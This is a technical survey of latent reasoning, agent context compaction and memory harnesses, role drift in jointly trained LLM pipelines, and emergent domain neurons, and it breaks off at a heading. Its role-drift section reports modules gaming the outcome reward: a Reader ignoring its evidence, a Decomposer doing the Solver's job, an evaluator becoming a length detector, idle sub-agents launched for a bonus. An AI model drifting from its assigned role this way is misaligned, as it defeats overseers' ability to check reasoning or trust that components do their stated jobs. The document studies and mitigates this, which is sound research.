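*Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning*, by Aichberger and Hochreiter (2026), describes a way to give a model an explicit workspace that contains no words. Their method, Reasoning in Memory (RiM), adds a fixed series of "memory blocks" after a question. Each block has an opening marker, two identical blank tokens and a closing marker. The tokens are the same for every question, but the activations at their positions depend on the question. The model processes all the blocks at once, so they add almost no delay.

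Blank tokens usually do little for a model that hasn't learned to use them, as with the dots in the file task. RiM therefore trains the model in two stages. In the first, the model has to predict the next step of a worked solution after each block, without seeing the other written steps. The only way to carry intermediate results forward is through activations. In the second stage, the model has to give the final answer y after every block, and training minimises

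L = −Σ_k α_k log p(y | x, m_1, …, m_k)

Here x is the question, m_1 to m_k are the blocks so far, and α_k gives later blocks more weight. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Model | Trained to answer directly | RiM | Trained to write out its steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15.4% | 33.6% | 39.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23.9% | 42.1% | 49.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.2% | 48.8% | 66.9% |

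RiM is much faster than written reasoning. Llama-3.2-1B began its answer after 16 milliseconds with RiM and after 420 with written reasoning. But every model was more accurate with written reasoning, the largest by 18 percentage points.

Aichberger and Hochreiter describe the blocks as working memory. The name fits the blocks better than a context window because they hold information that isn't in the text, and the designers know where the blocks are. Before training, the activations in the blocks were nearly the same for every question, but after training they differed between questions and between blocks.

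It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from holding intermediate results in RiM's blocks. Some of it may come from learning from worked solutions, which the model trained to answer directly never saw. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because RiM also outperformed Coconut, an earlier method that trains on worked solutions and generates its internal steps one at a time. However, after the second stage, Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy stayed at about 43% even when the number and size of the blocks varied widely. If each block held a further step of the calculation, having fewer blocks should matter more.

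Like decoding, the change in activations can show that the blocks hold information, but not that the model uses it. To test that, a researcher could copy the blocks' activations from one maths problem into another that differs in a single intermediate result. If the model's answer changed to match the copied result, the blocks would be storing information in the way the label "working memory" implies.

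## Context management trained into the model, and what the harness still does

An agent that repairs a large program can fill its context window several times over with commands, error messages and reasoning, and it then has to continue without most of that text. The usual solution is compaction, which replaces a long context with a shorter summary. Compaction began as a routine in the harness, and by 2026 several groups were training models to do it.

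### From a scripted routine to a trained skill

The simplest routine is a sliding window, which drops the oldest text when the context is full. Another prompts a model to summarise the history. Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, describe a highly tuned version used as a baseline for Composer, Cursor's programming agent. The prompt was thousands of tokens long, with nearly a dozen sections on what to preserve, and the compacted contexts averaged more than 5,000 tokens. With a prompt like this, engineers decide in advance what kinds of information the agent will need.

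Researchers then began to train parts of the process. Some trained a separate model to compress the history for an unchanged agent, while others trained the agent to work from summaries but didn't train the summarising. In *Beyond the Context Window*, Lu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained one model end to end to use tools and summarise its own history. On complex search tasks, their agent improved further when it could summarise more times than in training.

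Composer learns in a similar way. When its context reaches a fixed length, the harness inserts little more than "Please summarize the conversation". Composer thinks in a scratch space, writes a summary, and continues from the summary plus a record of its plan and remaining tasks. The final reward applies to every token it wrote, so training favours summaries that lead to success. The trained summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens. On Cursor's internal benchmark, they halved the error that compaction causes, compared with the tuned prompt. In one task, an early version of Composer had to make the game Doom run on a simulated processor. It worked on the task for 170 turns and reduced more than 100,000 tokens of history to about 1,000. In the summary, it noted that the program was ending in an abort routine and suggested finding out what called it.

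Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, give a fuller account of the training. Their agents had a context of 64,000 or 80,000 tokens. When fewer than 10,240 tokens remain, the harness adds a fixed instruction to summarise the goal, the completed actions, unresolved errors and likely next steps. The model writes a summary S, and the harness builds a new context:

new context = system prompt + S + last two turns

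This can happen up to three times per task. The model's actions and summaries then share a single reward for the whole attempt, based on whether the result is correct. The researchers did not score summaries separately because a hand-made measure might miss the details that matter later.

Sharing the reward creates a problem of timing. The algorithm gives less credit to tokens that are further from the reward. If it treats each stretch between compactions as a separate text with the reward at its end, an early summary seems closer to the outcome than it was. Li, Hou and colleagues therefore reduce the advantage A of a token according to N, the number of tokens the model wrote in later stretches:

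Â = (γλ)^N × A

The factor γλ is slightly below 1. If it is 0.9999 and the model writes another 10,000 tokens after an early token, that token keeps about 37% of its advantage.

The table shows success rates on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. All of these tests allowed compaction.

| Training | GLM-4.5-Air, SWE-bench | GLM-4.5-Air, Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7-Flash, SWE-bench | GLM-4.7-Flash, Terminal-Bench |
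|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 59.8% | 21.3% | 50.5% | 13.5% |
| Reinforcement learning without compaction | 62.5% | 23.6% | 48.2% | 12.4% |
| CompactionRL without training on the summaries | 64.5% | 21.7% | 54.5% | 12.4% |
| CompactionRL | 66.4% | 26.2% | 56.0% | 20.2% |

CompactionRL improved GLM-4.5-Air by 6.6 and 4.9 points. A version without training on the summaries still learned to act on compacted histories, which helps separate that skill from summarising. Acting on compacted histories accounts for most of the improvement on SWE-bench and almost none of it on Terminal-Bench, where the benefit came from learning to summarise. Each figure averages only three runs, with standard deviations of up to 2.8 points, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The method was later used to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

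A single reward for a long attempt gives little information about any one summary. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, added a more direct signal, based on the idea that an agent should behave the same with the summary as with the full history. The agent continues from its summary, and the same model then computes how probable each new token would have been with the full history. The advantage of a token a is

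A = log [ p(a | full history) / p(a | summary) ]

Suppose a summary leaves out the name of last year's Speaker, and the agent puts a wrong name in its next query. If that name had a probability of 0.5 given the summary but only 0.01 given the full history, its advantage is about −3.9. The summary also loses more reward the larger the total mismatch in what follows it. Adding this signal to the task reward raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success by 4.3 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.6 points on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions, compared with training on the task reward alone. On its own, the signal would preserve mistakes that the agent would have made with the full history, so it makes sense that Jiang and colleagues kept the task reward.

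### Letting the model choose what to set aside

In these systems, the model summarises when the harness prompts it to. VISTA, the system in *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (Xu, Li and Zhang, 2026), gives the model more control. It divides the context into labelled blocks and shows the model a dashboard with each block's size, age and status, and the remaining space. The model can delete blocks permanently or archive them. Archiving saves an exact copy to a file and leaves a short summary and the file path in the block's place. The model can reopen an archived block by reading the file. If the context exceeds the limit, the harness disables the other tools until the model has made room.

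VISTA works without training. On LOCA-Bench, whose tasks can run to millions of tokens, Gemini-3-Flash solved 17 of 75 tasks in an ordinary ReAct harness and 38 with VISTA. It solved 33 when a fixed rule did the archiving, and 28 when it had VISTA's tools but no dashboard. Without the dashboard, the four models tested had median errors of 24% to 37% when estimating a block's size. With it, Gemini archived less often (69 times rather than 255) and reopened archives more often (105 times rather than 57). Some of the model's apparent lack of skill therefore came from the harness not giving it enough information.

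Training helped too, but mainly on the kind of task the model had practised. The small model Qwen3-8B correctly answered 13.3% of BrowseComp-Plus questions in an ordinary harness, 20.0% with VISTA, and 31.3% with VISTA after reinforcement learning on similar questions. With VISTA and training on a different benchmark, GAIA, it answered only 21.3% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly. Judged by whether it can be reused on other tasks, what the model learned looks more like habits for one kind of search than a general memory manager.

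In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026), agents had no special memory tools, only a command line and a folder whose contents survive when the harness replaces the context. An agent must write a continuation file before each replacement, and it may save and reread anything else. The researchers trained one 4-billion-parameter model on shopping, programming, research and machine-learning tasks, rewarding only the results. The share of attempts in which the model voluntarily saved something, reread it and used it rose from 8.0% in the first quarter of training to 20.9% in the last. The model succeeded on 54.4% of test tasks, compared with 48.0% for the same base model trained with CompactionRL.

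Another version had six purpose-built memory tools and tried them in only 53 of 261,941 responses. Even before training, the model gave file commands a higher probability than these unfamiliar tools. This fits Venhoff and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform.

### The trigger, the selection and the stored text

"Memory manager" could refer to the trigger that starts compaction in these agents, the policy that selects what to keep, or the stored text. The table shows where each one is.

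| System | Trigger | Selection | Stored text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompactionRL | Harness, when little space remains | Weights, except that the harness keeps the latest turns | Summary in the context |
| Composer | Harness, at a fixed length | Weights | Summary in the context, with a record of the plan |
| VISTA | Model at any time, harness at the limit | Weights, helped by the dashboard | Exact copies in files, short summaries in the context |
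| Luo and colleagues' agent | Harness for the continuation file, model for other files | Weights | Files |

A fixed trigger is separable in the sense that an engineer can change it without changing the weights. Cassano and Rush tested Composer with triggers at 40,000 and 80,000 tokens. But removing the trigger can hurt performance. When Li, Hou and colleagues gave their trained GLM-4.5-Air a 160,000-token window and no compaction, its score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 66.4% to 61.8%. The model without reinforcement learning scored about the same in both setups, which suggests that training had adapted the weights to compaction.

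The stored text is also easy to replace, and doing so affects performance. When Luo and colleagues blanked their agent's saved files at the first context replacement, its average success fell by 14.1 points. Substituting files from a mismatched task lowered it by 11.5 points. The weights stayed the same, so the agent must have depended on the files' contents. A stricter test would change one stored fact and check whether the agent acts on the new version, as Mouseli and Moayedi did with written reasoning about locked files.

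The selection policy is harder to locate. Before training anything, Li, Hou and colleagues had GLM-4.7-Flash carry out the programming tasks and varied which model wrote its summaries. It solved 50.5% of tasks with its own summaries, 49.0% with summaries from Qwen3-30B-A3B and 55.5% with summaries from Qwen3.5-27B. Another model can therefore write the summaries, much as a smaller model could replace ReWOO's Planner. But this swap replaces a call to the model, not a component of its network. CompactionRL and Composer use the same weights for writing summaries and taking actions, and only the prompt differs. Nobody in these studies looked for components that select what to keep, or tested whether disabling them would leave the agent's other abilities intact.

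### A separate memory agent

A developer can also leave the acting model unchanged and have a second model manage its context. In *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a memory agent reads the eight most recent messages at every step and updates a bank of notes about the task and what the acting model has tried. It then adds either a short reminder or nothing to the acting model's next prompt. In one test, an airline customer claimed to have Gold status, but the airline's records listed a Regular member. Without the memory agent, the acting model paid compensation based on the claim. With the memory agent, it received a reminder to rely on the verified records.

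With Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 37.6% to 45.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 55.0% to 61.8% on τ²-Bench, the benchmark with simulated customers. When Opus 4.6 was also the acting model, the gains were only 2.4 and 2.5 points.

It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from memory. Opus is a stronger model than Sonnet, so some of its reminders may simply be good advice. When Wu, Zhang and colleagues removed the bank of notes but kept the reminders, Sonnet's overall success on τ²-Bench fell only from 61.2% to 60.8%. But success fell from 78% to 62% on airline tasks and rose from 58% to 67% on telecom tasks.

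The second model also has to be good at managing memory. Before it was trained as a memory agent, Qwen3.5-27B made a larger Qwen model slightly worse at command-line tasks. After training, it helped the larger model solve about three more of 85 Terminal-Bench tasks. The acting model's weights stayed fixed during this training, so the two models could not swap roles, as modules trained together sometimes do.

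A memory manager can therefore still be a separate module that a programmer can remove or replace. The smaller gains for Opus suggest that stronger models have less need for a memory manager, but two acting models are too few to establish a trend.

### Do models absorb the harness?

McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, argues that models keep absorbing the harness into their weights and that engineers then delete the parts that are no longer needed. He predicts that the harness will eventually serve mainly the people who supervise the agent, for instance by managing permissions and deciding when to interrupt them. As evidence, he quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as the first model "natively trained" to work across several context windows through compaction. He also reports that Anthropic deleted 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent.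 Similarly, *The importance of Agent Harness in 2026* reports that Vercel removed 80% of its agent's tools, after which the agent responded faster and took fewer steps.

Compaction partly fits this account. Composer now needs a single line for what used to take thousands of tokens of instructions, so the knowledge of what to keep has moved into the weights. The trigger and the storage are still in the harness. The evidence also shows only that the model now does something it used to need instructions for, not that a component has moved from one place to another, as "absorb" suggests. The model may have no part that corresponds to the deleted prompt.

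Training can also make a model depend more on its harness. Replacing compaction with a longer window made almost no difference to GLM-4.5-Air before reinforcement learning, but after CompactionRL it clearly lowered the model's score on SWE-bench Verified.

### The same model in different harnesses

McAteer agrees that the harness still matters and writes, "Half the agent is the harness." He cites a Harness-Bench result in which one model scored between 52.4 and 76.2 on the same 106 tasks, depending on the harness. A larger version of the benchmark, described in *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), suggests that such a wide range is unusual. It compares seven harnesses on 300 tasks, such as cleaning sales data or preparing a report from a folder of files. On the 274 general tasks, the gap between the best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the ten models and 39.2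 points for the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B.

Qwen performed worst in Goose, a harness with no dedicated tool for reading text files. Qwen kept trying to call one anyway, while other models read the files through the command line. In 38 of 237 inspected runs in another harness, Nanobot, compaction replaced tool results with a notice before the model had seen them.

Models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses, as the absorption account would predict. But the choice of harness still affected how often these models completed a task in full. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest average score, fully completed between 23% and 32% of tasks, depending on the harness. Yao and colleagues ran each combination of model and harness only once per task, so some of the variation is chance.

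Harder tasks can produce much larger gaps, even for strong models. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. The table shows success rates for two of the models on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% |
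| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% |
| The developer's own (Claude Code or Codex) | 49.2% | 55.6% |

Claude does better than GPT in OpenHands but far worse in PI. Neither model did best in its developer's own harness on this benchmark, although Claude did best in Claude Code on the other two.

The run records show what some of these differences involve. PI's command line has no default time limit, so a command that hangs can block the agent until the run's time is up. This happened in 34 runs on two of the benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on most of its commands in PI, so it had less need for the harness to set them. Kimi K3, another model in the study, often sent an edit command without the required content. OpenHands stops a run after several identical failures, and it ended 48 of Kimi's runs for this reason. In 180 of 192 sampled errors and other signs of failure, the model started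 the response itself. The ability to repair mistakes seems to be largely in the weights, but a model can't use it if the harness never reports the error or ends the run first.

Some of the largest effects come from what the harness keeps in a model's context. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that players have to work out without instructions. Its official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with this harness. When the harness kept the reasoning and used compaction, the same model scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI trains its models with both features, so they normally rely on them. But losing all earlier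 reasoning would also handicap a player that had never trained that way.

OpenAI was testing its own model, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later found a similar effect. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score on a separate set of games was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that keeps the reasoning and uses compaction. In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra took good notes, and even developed a compact notation for positions, rules and unfinished plans, but the notes didn't fully replace the lost reasoning. Both comparisons changed two settings at once, so they don't show how much compaction contributed.

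### Labels for the whole system

One way to keep the old labels is to apply them to the model and harness together. *The importance of Agent Harness in 2026* compares the model to a processor, the context window to a computer's working memory and the harness to its operating system. On this view, an agent's memory includes both the model's learned habits of summarising and the files and settings that preserve its text. Neither part is the whole memory, just as a computer needs both its processor and its disk to save a document.

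The label "memory" fits the whole system of model and harness well, because the system has parts that store and restore text, and changing them alters how well the agent performs. This also explains why the same model can seem forgetful in one harness and not in another. Tool use is similar to some extent, since the format template in the prompt sets Qwen3-8B's default tendency to call a tool and the weights determine how it responds to each request. The case for planning is weaker. A harness can store a written plan, as Composer's does, but in an agent trained end to end the model has to produce the plan, and calling the whole system a planner doesn't explain how.

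A label for the whole system is also of limited use when something goes wrong, because different failures of memory need different repairs. Suppose the agent looks up the same Speaker twice, apparently because it has lost the name. If the summary omitted the name, the fix is more training or a different summariser. If the harness removed the search result before the model processed it, an engineer can edit the harness code. If the name is still in the context but doesn't affect what the model does, a reminder might help, but better storage would not.

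## When named modules are trained together and stop doing their jobs

ReWOO's Planner, Worker and Solver were separate parts of a program, so a developer could tell which part did what. Developers can train a pipeline like this end to end while keeping the modules separate, updating each module's own weights to improve the final answer. But because the reward depends only on that answer, training can reward a module for doing something other than the job its name describes.

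This problem is older than language-model agents. Neural module networks answer questions about images or text by assembling small networks with names like "find" and "relocate". *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020) points out that training these modules only on final answers doesn't guarantee that each one does the task it is named for.

Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker looked for the same problem in pipelines of language models (*Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, 2026). They call it role drift, meaning that a module departs from its assigned role while the whole system's accuracy holds steady or improves.

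### Two pipelines and one reward

The search pipeline answers yes-or-no questions from HotpotQA. A query generator rewrites the question as a search query, a fixed keyword search fetches passages from Wikipedia, and a Reader answers the question. The query generator and the Reader both start from Qwen2.5-3B but have separate trainable weights. The Reader is prompted to answer from the passages, or to report that they don't support an answer.

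The decomposition pipeline answers MuSiQue questions, which require combining several facts. A Decomposer receives a question with some supporting passages and splits it into two to four simpler ones. If a later question depends on the first answer, the Decomposer should write "#1" in place of that answer. A Solver then answers the questions in order. The Decomposer's prompt gives "What is the population of #1?" as a good sub-question and "What is the population of Nepal?" as a bad one.

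The Decomposer has 7 billion parameters and the Solver only 0.5 billion. Cao and colleagues chose a weak Solver partly because developers pair a strong planner with cheap workers in practice, and partly to increase the pressure to drift.

In both pipelines, reinforcement learning rewarded only a correct final answer, though the Reader had some supervised training first. The role prompts stayed in place throughout, so any drift from those roles happened despite explicit instructions.

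### What the modules did instead

The researchers altered the Reader's passages to test whether it used them. One question was whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state. The original passages place both in California, so the answer is yes. The altered passages place Mount Diablo in Nevada, so a Reader that uses them should answer no.

At the start of reinforcement learning, the Reader's answers matched the altered passages 86% of the time. This fell to 54%, close to the 50.6% that a Reader ignoring the passages would score, while the pipeline's accuracy rose. (The study's table gives 59% for epoch 9.) Cao and colleagues explain that the keyword search sometimes fetches the wrong passage, so the Reader's memory is often the safer source, and the reward is the same whichever source it uses.

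The Reader still used the passages to some extent. When the researchers gave it an unrelated passage, its accuracy was 19%, compared with 45% in normal use. A Reader that answered purely from memory should score about the same in both cases. The trained Reader seems to have still needed a passage on the right subject to answer, but to have relied less on what the passage said. Even 45% is worse than guessing on yes-or-no questions, presumably because the Reader could leave questions unanswered. Part of the improvement in accuracy may therefore have come from answering more often.

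The Decomposer changed more abruptly. At first, 14% of its sub-questions contained an answer that the Solver was supposed to find. After the fourth epoch, this share tripled within a single epoch and eventually reached 60%. It rose in all three training runs, by a factor of two to five.

One question asks which county borders the one containing Imperial, Texas. The Decomposer should have generated a sub-question about where Imperial is, then one about which county borders #1, the answer to the first. Instead, it copied "Pecos County, Texas" from the passages into its second and third sub-questions. This did part of the Solver's job, but the Solver still had to find the final answer, Crockett County. The 60% figure therefore doesn't mean that the Decomposer revealed the final answer that often.

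An engineer could still have replaced either module with another model. Both were separable parts, but their labels had become partly false.

### Measuring the effect of a role prompt

Cao and colleagues also propose a way to prevent drift. They compare a module's predictions under its role prompt with its predictions under a neutral prompt that leaves out the role. For each possible next token v, the role utility is

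u(v) = log p(v | role prompt) − log p(v | neutral prompt)

A positive value means that the role prompt makes the token more likely. Suppose the Decomposer has written "What is the population of" and is choosing between "#" and "Nepal". These probabilities are invented for illustration:

| Next token | Role prompt | Neutral prompt | Role utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| "#" | 0.6 | 0.3 | log(0.6/0.3) = +0.69 |
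| "Nepal" | 0.2 | 0.4 | log(0.2/0.4) = −0.69 |

If training shrinks these utilities to +0.10 and −0.10, the role prompt has lost most of its influence. Their method, Role Anchor, penalises this change. It keeps a frozen copy of the module from before reinforcement learning and computes the average squared difference between the old and new utilities:

penalty = ½ [ (0.10 − 0.69)² + (−0.10 + 0.69)² ] ≈ 0.35

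In practice, the method uses the five most likely tokens at each position and averages over positions. It first subtracts the mean utility of those tokens, because adding the same amount to every token's utility doesn't change the module's relative preferences. In the example, the mean is already zero. Training maximises the reward minus λ times the penalty, where λ sets how strong the anchor is.

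The penalty preserves the effect of the role prompt, but this doesn't guarantee that the module keeps its role. In the example, the odds of "#" against "Nepal" are 3 to 1 under the role prompt and 3 to 4 under the neutral one, so the role prompt multiplies them by four. Suppose training changed these odds to 1 to 5 and 1 to 20. The role prompt would still multiply them by four and the penalty would be zero, but the Decomposer would usually plant the answer. This didn't happen in the experiments, where the anchored Decomposer's rate of planting answers stayed at about 14%.

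The method also depends on the role prompt having a useful effect before training. Cao and colleagues tested the untrained models and found modest effects. The Decomposer planted answers in 13% of sub-questions with the role prompt and 21% with the neutral one. The Reader followed altered passages 66% of the time with the role prompt and 58% with the neutral one.

### How much of the improvement was drift?

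The table compares the pipelines after training with and without the anchor, averaged over three runs.

| Pipeline | Measure | Outcome reward only | With Role Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Accuracy | 44.7% | 38.0% |
| Search | Follows altered passages | 58.9% | 86.9% |
| Search | Accuracy with an unrelated passage | 18.7% | 3.0% |
| Decomposition | Accuracy | 55.0% | 29.7% |
| Decomposition | Sub-questions that contain an answer | 59.6% | 14.3% |
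| Decomposition | Accuracy without passages | 5.0% | 8.0% |

Keeping the Reader to its role lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points, and keeping the Decomposer to its role lowered it by 25. Reinforcement learning raised the decomposition pipeline's accuracy by 31 points without the anchor, but only by about 6 with it. On average across the runs, 86% of the gain disappeared, with a spread of 19 points.

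Cao and colleagues interpret the lost 86% of the improvement as the part that depended on breaking the role. They are probably right about much of it, since a very weak Solver has little chance unless the Decomposer helps. But the anchor might block legitimate learning too, and the 86% would include that loss. When the researchers varied λ, stronger anchors reduced planting almost steadily, while accuracy first fell and then partly recovered, to 35% at the strongest setting. If accuracy depended only on how much the Decomposer cheated, it should have kept falling. But the recovery could be noise, because the same setting averaged about 30% in the main experiment.

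In the search pipeline, a very light anchor seemed to improve both measures, raising accuracy from 34% to 41% and evidence-following from 75% to 90%. However, the unanchored figures in this comparison differ greatly from those in the main results, so it is weak evidence that enforcing a role need not lower accuracy.

The researchers also compared the directions in which training moved the weights. They averaged the unanchored updates from the epochs of strongest drift and called the result the drift direction. Unanchored updates to the Decomposer aligned with it (+0.50), partly because the researchers computed the direction from those same updates. Anchored updates showed almost no alignment (−0.06). This fits the researchers' view that the anchor blocks drift, but updates in unrelated directions would also score near zero.

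These models were small, and the test sets had 176 and 200 questions. In the decomposition pipeline, cheating was also easy and strongly rewarded. The Decomposer would gain less from cheating if the Solver were capable. The 86% figure therefore applies to this pairing, and modules in other pipelines could drift much less from their roles.

Drift can matter even when accuracy is high. Companies often give an agent a search tool so that its answers change when their documents do, which doesn't work if the Reader keeps its old answer. If the Decomposer solves the problem itself, it is also harder to hand the sub-questions to cheaper models or check the reasoning step by step.

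### Planners and evaluators in other systems

*ReMA* (2025) trains two agents together, one to plan the solution to a maths problem and the other to carry out the plan. In one experiment with an added reward for consistency, the planner began writing detailed solutions and the other agent began checking them. The paper calls this a "role reversal".

In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that ReMA's reasoning agent could also become lazy, often returning a blank or copying the planner, which ended up doing nearly all the reasoning. They measured each agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to that agent's message and recording how much its predictions for the next message changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but the reasoning agent's influence shrank as training went on. Accuracy on 500 maths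 problems changed little, from 75.0% to 74.4%, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

They trace part of the problem to the training formula, which divides each attempt's learning signal by its number of turns. A turn in a two-turn solution gets a weight of 1/2, while a turn in an equally successful four-turn solution gets 1/4. Training therefore favours short conversations, and conversations with a lazy agent tend to be short. Removing the division helped but didn't fully solve the problem. Unlike the Decomposer, which took over because the Solver was weak, the planner took over because of a detail of the algorithm.

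An evaluator can also stop doing its intended job. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to solve maths problems and an evaluator to accept its answers or send them back. The two had separate weights but received the same reward for a correct final answer. With 4-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose from 48% to 75%, but the evaluator mostly learned to detect whether the length limit had cut off an attempt. A fixed rule that retried every cut-off attempt did about as well without an evaluator.

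| Model size | Problems solved after a wrong first attempt | Evaluator stated the right answer first | Accuracy with trained evaluator | Accuracy with fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 408 | 344 | 39.5% | 34.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 293 | 88 | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| 4 billion | 503 | 34 | 75.2% | 74.9% |

The evaluator was largely a second solver in the smallest model and close to a length detector in the largest. The label and the training method were the same, so neither was enough to predict what the evaluator would do.

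After training, the generator was apparently doing some of the evaluating. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter generator finished nearly all its first attempts, and 49% of the finished ones were correct. Afterwards it finished only 40% of them, but 98% of those were correct. It left doubtful attempts unfinished, which showed which ones needed another turn.

Roles can also fail to develop because nothing requires them. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) describes a planner, an executor and a critic played by one 7-billion-parameter model with fixed weights. An optimiser could rewrite their prompts, but it rewrote only the executor's. The planner's advice changed the executor's action 14% of the time.

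*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) tested this dependence by separating trained partners in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Both agents could still deliver meals alone in a kitchen where each could reach everything. When the layout forced them to cooperate, the pair averaged 7.6 deliveries, but neither agent could deliver anything alone. The agents divided the labour because the layout required it, which the reward by itself had not led them to do.

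### Making a role part of the training

Developers can therefore train a module to match its label as well as test whether it does. Besides anchoring the module to its prompt, they can reward it for doing its own job. *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adds a role-specific reward to the team's reward. In its programming system, for example, the tester earns credit when a known correct program passes its tests. On a path-finding task, two jointly trained agents solved 96% of the problems, but only 6% after the researchers swapped their weights. The agents were not interchangeable, but the swap doesn't show that each had kept its assigned job, because it also gave each model a prompt and inputs it hadn't trained on. The conversation records are more direct evidence, since they show one agent writing path-finding programs while the other checked the results and chose the moves.

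Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, give separate rewards to a searcher and a generator that share the same weights. Let s be 1 if the search results are sufficient, a be 1 if the answer is correct, and v be 1 if the generator declines to answer. The others are otherwise 0, and the rewards are

searcher: s(1 − v)

generator: s·a + (1 − s)·v

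If the searcher finds enough evidence but the generator answers wrongly, the searcher gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. If the evidence is insufficient, the generator earns its reward by declining to answer. This method averaged 42.3% accuracy over seven sets of questions with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 39.6% for Search-R1, so rewarding roles separately doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

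It may not stop the kind of drift seen in the Reader, though. In these experiments, the search also counted as sufficient whenever the generator's answer was correct, so a generator that ignored the documents and answered correctly from memory would still receive the full reward. Role-specific rewards can also create new shortcuts. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes how a bonus for parallel work can lead an orchestrator to launch sub-agents that do nothing useful.

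Another option is to train only one module. *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (2025) describes a system with a planner, executor, verifier and answer generator in which only the planner learns. The other three can't change how they respond to a given input, but the planner learns from the final outcome and could take over some of their work, as the Decomposer did.

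Developers can also restrict what a module can write. Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Division of Labor*, tested this on untrained teams of a planner, an executor and a reviewer. They gave the planner an output format with no field for a final answer, and it never stated one. However, a judge model still found no real division of labour in 7% to 19% of first rounds, because the planner could work through the problem inside its plan. The format also caused 8% to 17% of runs to fail before finishing. When Yang and colleagues instead removed the role instructions, all three agents usually tried to solve the whole problem. The team's first answers were at least as accurate as with the instructions for two of the three models, and about as accurate for the third.

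## Separate neurons for language, formal, social and physical reasoning

The Decomposer and the Solver were separate modules because Cao and colleagues gave each its own weights. A single model has no such boundary, so any division of labour among its neurons has to develop in training. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) found such a division in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. These results are the strongest evidence so far that a language model can develop partly separate modules that nobody designed. But the modules correspond to subjects, such as grammar and everyday physics, rather than to jobs such as planning and remembering.

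### Scoring every neuron at once

Han and colleagues put together 46 tasks in four domains. Eight tasks test language (grammar and word meaning), 20 test formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine test reasoning about physical objects, and nine test reasoning about people. They chose these domains because neuroscientists have linked each one to a different network in the human brain.

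Every task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers. One formal pair is "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". In a physical pair, a flashlight points at charcoal in one prompt and at a steel knife in the other, and the question is whether the surface absorbs or reflects the light. In a social pair, Ali has either won or lost a competition, and the question is how Ali feels.

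Activation patching could show which neurons a task depends on, but it needs a new run for every neuron, and these models have 1.3 to 2.5 million neurons in their MLP blocks. Han and colleagues instead used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching every neuron at once. It needs one run on each prompt and one calculation of how sensitive the answer is to each activation. A neuron's score is

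score = (z_original − z_alternative) × g

Here the two z values are the neuron's activations on the two prompts, and g is how much the model's preference for the right answer grows per unit of activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on "The keys on the table" and 1 on "The key on the table", and each extra unit adds 0.2 to the model's preference for "are" over "is". The neuron then scores 0.4. A neuron scores zero if it distinguishes "keys" from "key" just as well but doesn't affect the model's choice of verb.

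For each task, the researchers kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores. They measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If each list had 2,000 neurons, that would be about 457 and 117 shared neurons. Two random lists of that size would share about two, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance.

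A clustering algorithm given only the overlaps sorted the tasks into nearly the same four groups. But the neurons for all four domains lie mostly in the same middle and late layers, and only the language neurons are also common in early layers.

### Damaging one domain at a time

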